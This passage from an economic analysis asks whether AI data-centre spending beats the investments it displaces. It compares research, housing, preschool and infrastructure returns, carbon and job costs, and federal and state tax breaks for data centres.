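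Unmeasured investment can explain only part of the weakness in productivity growth. Goldman's economists think companies spend about as much on reorganising around AI and building software for it as on hardware. If that spending rose from nothing in 2022 to 1.8% of GDP in 2026, and none of it was counted, the statistics understated productivity growth by about 0.45 percentage points a year. Adding that to the 0.7% growth in TFP gives less than 1.2%, well short of the 2% of the 1990s, and the 1990s figure probably missed some investment too.

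A delay can excuse any disappointing figure, so the argument is useful only if some finding could count against it. There are at least three:

- Companies that reorganised early should pull ahead. If those that began in 2023 and 2024 are no more productive by 2028 than similar companies that waited, delay is a poor explanation. The developers whom He and colleagues followed, whose output kept rising with experience, fit the argument so far.
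- The understatement depends on hidden investment growing. Once it levels off, measured productivity should speed up. If AI spending flattens and TFP growth is still below 1% several years later, the argument has failed.
- Companies must be making the hidden investment. Baslandze and colleagues found shallow use, and a company that only rents a chatbot has little reorganisation to hide. It may still gain later by using AI more seriously, but its present results are not understated.

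Delay also weakens the case for building so much so soon. Chips wear out quickly, so if customers need five or ten years to reorganise, much of their gain will come from equipment that nobody has bought yet, and today's chips will have to earn back their cost from the smaller gains available now.

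## Whether the displaced investment would have been more useful

Even a modest gain from AI would justify the spending if the displaced projects would have yielded less. Testing this means working out where the money would otherwise have gone, then valuing AI and the alternatives in the same way.

### Where the money would otherwise go

If Amazon cancelled a $10 billion data centre, it could buy back its own shares, build warehouses, invest in another technology, buy a company abroad or borrow less. If it bought back shares, the shareholders who sold would spend or reinvest the cash. If it borrowed less, investors who would have bought its bonds would buy someone else's. Interest rates would fall slightly, and a few more families could afford a mortgage.

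Money not spent on data centres would reach a school or a clinic only if a government taxed or borrowed it and chose to spend it there. Four hyperscalers plan $730 billion of capital spending for 2026, about 15 times the budget of the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research. Even if the companies cancelled every data centre, the institutes would get more money only if Congress voted for it.

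Cancelling $10 billion of data centres would free only a little over $3 billion of building and electrical work for other projects, because most of the cost is imported computers. The people who do most of that work could build or wire hospitals instead. Chip and server factories abroad would lose most of the remaining spending, and the United States would owe less to foreigners.

Comparing AI capital spending with a health or climate budget is weak evidence of what AI has displaced. The comparison can show the scale of the spending, and that a rich country can find 1% or 2% of GDP for a new purpose within a few years.

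### What the critics argue

Krugman gives two reasons not to trust the market's choice of AI over other investments. First, the tax code makes taxpayers bear part of the cost, especially since the 2025 tax law, so a data centre can be profitable for its owners without being worthwhile for the country. Second, private investors also waste money. Meta spent $80 billion on the "metaverse", a set of virtual worlds, and then largely abandoned it. Krugman thinks people treat failed public projects as proof that governments can do nothing right, but dismiss failed private ones.

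Meta's failed metaverse project shows that large companies can spend unwisely. Meta plans capital expenditure of far more than $80 billion this year, and its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the shareholder votes, so other investors cannot stop him. But one failure does not show how often such investments fail. Property developers also waste money on office towers that stay half empty, so a general distrust of private investors is as much a reason to doubt the displaced projects as to doubt AI.

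Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, argues that a project's opportunity cost depends on realistic alternatives and their full social return. In West London, for example, data centres had taken up much of the spare grid capacity, and from 2022 grid companies warned some housing developers that they might wait until 2037 for a connection. At a discount rate of 5%, a ten-year delay reduces a home's present value to society by 39%. Universities face a similar choice when they buy GPUs with money that could have paid for other laboratories or teaching.

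Data centres were not the only cause of the London shortage, and Marciniak accepts that such examples do not show that AI has a lower social return than the alternatives. Showing that would require estimates of both returns.

### What the alternatives are worth

Economists compare projects by adding up the benefits to everyone and discounting those that arrive later. Suppose a dollar of investment earns society 8% a year indefinitely, after upkeep, and the discount rate is 5%. The dollar is then worth 8 ÷ 5 = $1.60 today. At a return of 5%, it is worth $1.

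**Infrastructure.** In a 2014 review of 68 studies, the economists Pedro Bom and Jenny Ligthart found that a 1% increase in public capital, such as roads and water pipes, raises output by about 0.1%. If public capital is worth about three quarters of GDP, an extra dollar of it adds 13 cents of output a year, or 9 to 10 cents after subtracting wear. That makes the dollar worth nearly $2. In 2016 the Congressional Budget Office made a less optimistic estimate, that federal investment returns about half as much as private investment. If private investment earns 10%, a dollar of federal investment earns 5 cents a year and is worth $1.

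**Research.** Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, use a short formula:

benefit per dollar = (growth in income per person ÷ discount rate) ÷ research spending as a share of GDP

Each year's research makes the country permanently richer. American income per person has grown by about 1.8% a year, and research has taken about 2.7% of GDP. At a discount rate of 5%, the benefit is (1.8% ÷ 5%) ÷ 2.7%, or $13.30 for each dollar spent on research. The figure falls to $4.90 if research takes 20 years to pay off, and to between $4 and $5.30 if the cost includes the new equipment that puts ideas to use.

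Jones and Summers conservatively estimate that a dollar spent on research produces about $5 in benefits on average, and $10 or even $20 after allowing for better health or for flaws in measuring inflation. The benefit of an additional dollar matters more for policy than the average, and they put it at between $3.70 and $11.40. Their method usefully includes failed projects. Its main weakness is that it credits research with nearly all growth, including growth from improvements that workers discover on the job.

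**Housing.** A new home is worth the rent it could fetch, minus upkeep. Òscar Jordà and colleagues found in 2019 that housing had returned about 7% a year after inflation across 16 countries since 1870, but part of that return came from rising prices, which a new home does not create. Rent alone suggests that each dollar spent on building homes produces a little over $1 of value. The value is higher where planning rules keep homes scarce. If a home costs $400,000 to build, including the land, and buyers will pay $600,000, each dollar spent produces $1.50 of value.

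*A Unified Welfare Analysis of Government Policies* (Hendren and Sprung-Keyser, 2020) compares 133 American policy changes. It divides what each policy is worth to the people it helps by its net cost to the government, after counting the extra taxes those people pay and the benefits they stop needing.

Suppose a preschool place costs $10,000 and is worth $15,000 to the child, who later pays $7,000 more in tax. The net cost is $3,000, so the ratio of benefit to net cost is 5. The return per dollar spent is lower, at $2.20, because the child and the taxpayer together gain $22,000 from $10,000 of spending.

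| Programme | Worth to recipients per dollar of final cost |
|---|---|
| Perry Preschool | About 44 |
| Abecedarian preschool | 12 |
| Health and education for low-income children, average | Over 5 |
| Most programmes for adults | 0.5 to 2 |
| Health insurance for adults | 0.40 to 1.63 |
| Housing vouchers and food stamps | 0.65 to 1.04 |

Perry Preschool's ratio is so high because the government recovered about 92 cents of each dollar it spent, while the children gained about $3.50. Results vary a lot even among programmes for the young, and job training and some college subsidies did much worse than average. A programme with a ratio below 1 can still be worthwhile, since a voter may reasonably prefer giving 80 cents to a hungry family to giving a dollar to a shareholder.

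### What AI gives other people

The same test for AI should count gains that its owners never receive. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948, while customers and imitators got the rest. If the same share applied to AI, every dollar of profit would come with more than $40 in gains for other people. That ratio may be reasonable for inventing the technology but not for building one more data centre, which mostly earns an ordinary payment for equipment and power.

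In 2025, Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson tried to measure what consumers gain from generative AI by asking Americans how much they would have to be paid to give it up for a month. Users' answers averaged $98, or about $97 billion a year for 82 million users. The same users paid AI companies about $7 billion in 2024.

But this figure is also an average, and extra capacity serves the less valuable uses. Suppose a new data centre lowers the price of a unit of computing from $100 to $88. Customers value the extra units they buy at less than $100, since they did not buy them at that price, but at least $88. The average value is about $94, so customers gain about $6 for every $88 they spend, or 7 cents per dollar. Existing customers also save money, but data centre owners lose the same amount.

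Scientific results are probably the largest gain that doesn't appear in company accounts, but they do not rise in proportion to spending. DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, trained AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its makers a share of a Nobel Prize, on the equivalent of 100 to 200 GPUs over a few weeks. The model one-gigawatt campus holds 421,000 GPUs. Today's leading models need far more computing than AlphaFold did, so extra capacity does lead to some discoveries, though nobody has a good estimate of how many.

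Jones and Summers offer one argument for a higher figure. If new ideas become useful only once companies build them into equipment, research and equipment together produce the gain of $4 to $5.30 per dollar spent, and data centres are the equipment for AI research. But this average covers every technology of the past 60 years, so it may not hold for the next AI data centre.

### What AI costs other people

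The cost of carbon emissions is fairly easy to estimate. Gas plants that emit 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour would emit 3.5 million tonnes a year to supply the model campus. At $190 a tonne, the value the Environmental Protection Agency used in 2023, the damage is about $670 million a year, or about 7% of what the campus needs to earn. A campus that runs on new wind or solar power would do much less damage. Higher power bills hurt households more visibly, though most of that cost is a transfer to the owners of power plants.

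Job losses are harder to fit into this comparison. When a company replaces a clerk with AI, part of its saving comes from the clerk's lost income, and the country loses only the output forgone while the clerk is out of work or in a worse job. Those losses can last. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter found in 2011 that men who lost steady jobs in mass layoffs lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of earnings over their lives, even when unemployment was low. For 100,000 workers on $70,000 a year, that would be nearly $10 billion. Marciniak cites evidence that freelancers in exposed occupations lost both work and pay after the first popular text and image tools appeared. Cancelling one campus would prevent few of these job losses, since the models would still exist.

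Safety risks could outweigh everything else, and they are the hardest to estimate. American regulators value preventing a death at more than $10 million. Suppose another $100 billion of data centres raised every American's chance of dying in an AI disaster by one in 10,000. At $10 million a life, the cost would be $1,000 a person, or $340 billion. If the added risk were one in a million, the cost would be $3.4 billion. If the computing led to a medicine that lowered the risk of death by the same amount, the benefit would be equally large.

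### The federal write-off

Public money is a separate question because the government could spend it directly on something else. The largest federal subsidy usually cited is in the 2025 tax law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it, whereas the ordinary schedule spreads the deduction for a server over six tax years.

The total deduction is the same whether a company takes it all at once or on the ordinary schedule. At the 21% corporate tax rate, a $100 server eventually saves its owner $21 in tax. If money is worth 8% a year to the company, getting the $21 at once is worth $2.60 more than getting it on the ordinary schedule. In effect, the government gives the company an interest-free loan, and the benefit is worth about 2.6% of the server's price.

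Headline estimates of the tax breaks are much larger. *Six Companies Reaped Record-Setting $83 Billion in Federal Tax Breaks Last Year* (2026), from ITEP, a research group that favours higher corporate taxes, attributes $68 billion of the total to Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. Gardner's earlier ITEP analysis, *Four Big Tech Companies Avoid $51 Billion in Taxes* (2026), finds that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla paid 4.9% of their American profits in federal income tax.

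These sums include tax breaks that have little to do with data centres. ITEP counts $13.7 billion of breaks for Meta, of which accelerated write-offs made up $5 billion, according to Quartz. The sums also include tax that companies have only postponed. If the four hyperscalers spend about $300 billion on servers and networking in the United States this year, the lasting value of the write-off to them is about $8 billion.

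Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025) calculated that Alphabet's expected tax saving of $17.9 billion for that year could have paid for food stamps for 7.5 million people. This is a fairer comparison than one between capital spending and a health budget, because Congress could have kept the tax and spent the revenue on food stamps. But Alphabet will pay some of that tax later, while food stamps need funding every year.

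The write-off is still expensive. In *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions*, Brosy (2025) cites an official estimate of $363 billion over ten years for all companies, and expects it to cost a further $302 billion over the following 15. The annual cost falls because part of the early cost is a matter of timing. Brosy supports the policy in principle because it encourages new investment instead of rewarding old investment. The write-off and two other business provisions would together raise investment by 1.5% in 2035. But the whole law adds only 0.4% to the country's stock of capital, less than half of what those three provisions would add alone, because the government's extra borrowing crowds out private investment.

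Krugman's argument depends on whether the tax code favours data centres over what they displace. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) estimates the share of a new investment's lifetime return that goes in tax. The last column below shows the pre-tax return each asset must earn to leave its funders 6%.

| Corporate investment, typical mix of funding | Tax on the return | Return needed before tax |
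|---|---|---|
| Research | −47.2% | 4.1% |
| Factory buildings | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| Equipment, including servers | 3.3% | 6.2% |
| Rental housing | 17.7% | 7.3% |
| Offices and shops | 22.1% | 7.7% |

Krugman is right that the tax code tilts investment towards servers and away from flats and offices. Investors will buy a server that earns 6.3% but won't build a block of flats that would earn 7.2%. At the margin, each $100 billion that moves from rental housing to servers for this reason costs the country about $1.1 billion a year. The tilt doesn't explain any loss of factories, which get nearly the same tax treatment as servers under a temporary provision, or of owner-occupied homes, which are taxed at about −0.9%.

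Companies that buy servers with borrowed money receive a subsidy, because the tax rate on debt-financed equipment is −21.2%. Hyperscalers are borrowing more, so the subsidy now applies to more of their spending. Even so, the tax law probably explains little of the boom. The Congressional Research Service expects the law's new write-offs to raise business investment by about 1.4%, and Brosy notes that small companies and those short of cash respond most.

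Two Democratic senators, Mark Warner and Ron Wyden, have proposed new taxes on the industry. The Tax Foundation, which generally favours lower taxes on investment, objects that a 4% tax on sales would take 40% of the profit of a company with a 10% profit margin. It also warns that companies might build abroad instead. Building abroad would free up American electricians and power, but it would not reduce carbon emissions or safety risks.

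### State sales-tax exemptions

Between 36 and 40 states, depending on the count, give data centres tax breaks, mostly by exempting their equipment from sales tax. These breaks now cost far more than legislators expected. Most of the figures below come from Bloomberg Tax.

| State | Early cost or estimate | Later cost |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | About $100 million a year | $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025 |
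| Texas | $130 million | Over $1 billion in fiscal 2025 |
| Georgia | $10 million in 2020 | $625 million five years later |
| Illinois | $10 million | $370 million by the fourth year |

Georgia has since raised its estimate for fiscal 2026 to $2.5 billion, according to AutoInformed. Texas expects to forgo more than $3 billion in its 2028–29 budget, according to *Texas lawmakers question whether multibillion-dollar data center tax break still benefits the state* (Gainey, 2026). At least 14 states do not disclose the cost.

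The sales tax exemption costs money every year because servers wear out and have to be replaced. *Big tech is investing millions in data centers* (Hong, 2026) cites a Tax Foundation estimate that a $5 billion data centre can easily spend more than $1 billion a year on equipment. The model campus has $28 billion of computers that last five years, so at a 6% sales tax the exemption is worth $1.7 billion at the start and about $340 million in every later year.

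The exemption brings few permanent jobs. A 100-megawatt campus employs 100 to 200 people, according to *Welcome the Plants, Question the Abatements* (Hill, 2026), a draft paper by an intern at the American Institute for Economic Research. A campus ten times larger might employ 2,000 at most, in which case the exemption would cost about $170,000 per job each year. If it employed 357, the number planned for the large Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, the cost would be over $900,000.

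Those sums assume that the campus would not have come without the exemption. Hill cites a review by the economist Timothy Bartik, who found that incentives of all kinds cause about 12% of the investment they subsidise. But Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2019 that 90% of the exempted data centre investment would not have come to the state without the tax break. The auditors attribute 74,000 jobs to the industry, including builders and suppliers. If the exemption caused 90% of those jobs, each cost about $24,000 a year. If it caused 12%, each cost about $180,000.

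Both figures could be right for different questions. Developers can choose among many states, so a tax break may decide where a data centre goes without changing whether anyone builds it. Virginia would then gain jobs at Ohio's expense, with no national gain, and both states would give up revenue.

Many economists think sales taxes should fall on shoppers and not on business equipment, so exempting servers is sensible if other businesses get the same treatment. Data centres pay local property tax and use few public services. Loudoun County in Virginia gets about 38% of its general revenue from them. Hill therefore concludes that communities should welcome data centres but drop the special tax breaks.

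Some states are already repealing their tax exemptions for data centres. Repeal could add 7% or more to the cost of a project, according to Collins (2026), in *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions*. The governor of Washington State has proposed ending its last exemption for new data centres, in a plan that would raise more than $25 million a year, as Robinson (2026) reports in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*. The state had earlier ended its exemption for replacement servers, and the governor's office expects that change to raise $60 million a year. Virginia will tax data centres' electricity but keep its exemption, according to Taylor (2026), in *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*.

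### Moving $100 billion

If companies spent $100 billion less on data centres, the cheaper credit might fund the following mix. About half of the money goes to other investment, as in the rough national count for the boom so far. The returns are assumptions.

| Where the $100 billion goes | Amount | Social return | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | $30 billion | 6% | $1.8 billion |
| Factories, offices and other business investment | $20 billion | 10% | $2.0 billion |
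| Lower foreign debt and more consumption | $50 billion | 5% | $2.5 billion |
| Total | $100 billion | 6.3% | $6.3 billion |

If the data centres earn their owners 8% after all costs, they yield $8 billion a year. Carbon damage from gas-fired power reduces this by $1.6 billion, to $6.4 billion. That is almost equal to the yield from the displaced investment, before counting any gain to customers.

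Customers' gains then make a large difference, because customers pay so much relative to the investment. The model campus costs $41 billion and needs about $21 billion a year from final customers, so $100 billion of data centres needs about $51 billion a year. For each dollar customers pay, every 10 cents they gain beyond it adds about $5 billion a year. The next table shows how large that gain must be for the data centres to match other uses of the money, valued at a discount rate of 5%.

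| Use of the $100 billion | Value today | Customers' gain needed per dollar they pay |
|---|---|---|
| Mix funded by cheaper credit | $126 billion | None |
| Housing vouchers or food stamps | $65–104 billion | None |
| Preschool programme like the example above | $220 billion | 9 cents |
| Research, lowest estimate for an extra dollar | $370 billion | 24 cents |
| Research, conservative average | $500 billion | 36 cents |

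A gain of 7 cents, as in the example of the falling computing price, would rank data centres well ahead of the credit mix, slightly behind the preschool programme and far behind research. The returns to the public programmes are less certain than the table suggests, because another $100 billion would raise American research spending by about a tenth, and good scientists and preschool teachers take years to train. A $100 billion tax on the companies would also cut data centre spending by less than that, since they could pay part of it by reducing share buybacks.

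The size of the displacement affects this comparison much less than the critics imply. If only $10 billion of the $100 billion went to other investment, roughly what Goldman Sachs' estimate implies, the mix would yield 5.3% instead of 6.3%.

The owners' return matters more. If it fell to 4% because chips wore out early, customers would have to gain about 8 cents per dollar for data centres to match the credit mix. Sales taken from rivals have a similar effect. If a tenth of the $51 billion came from customers who left another AI company, leaving its computers idle, the country would lose up to $5 billion a year until that company cut back. That would more than cancel a 7-cent gain.

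The outcome therefore depends mainly on the benefit of new AI capacity to people who neither own it nor pay its full value, and on how much of its revenue is new. At 7 cents, the data centres would be worth about $200 billion. The one-in-10,000 risk of disaster would cost more than that, and a useful discovery could be worth far more.
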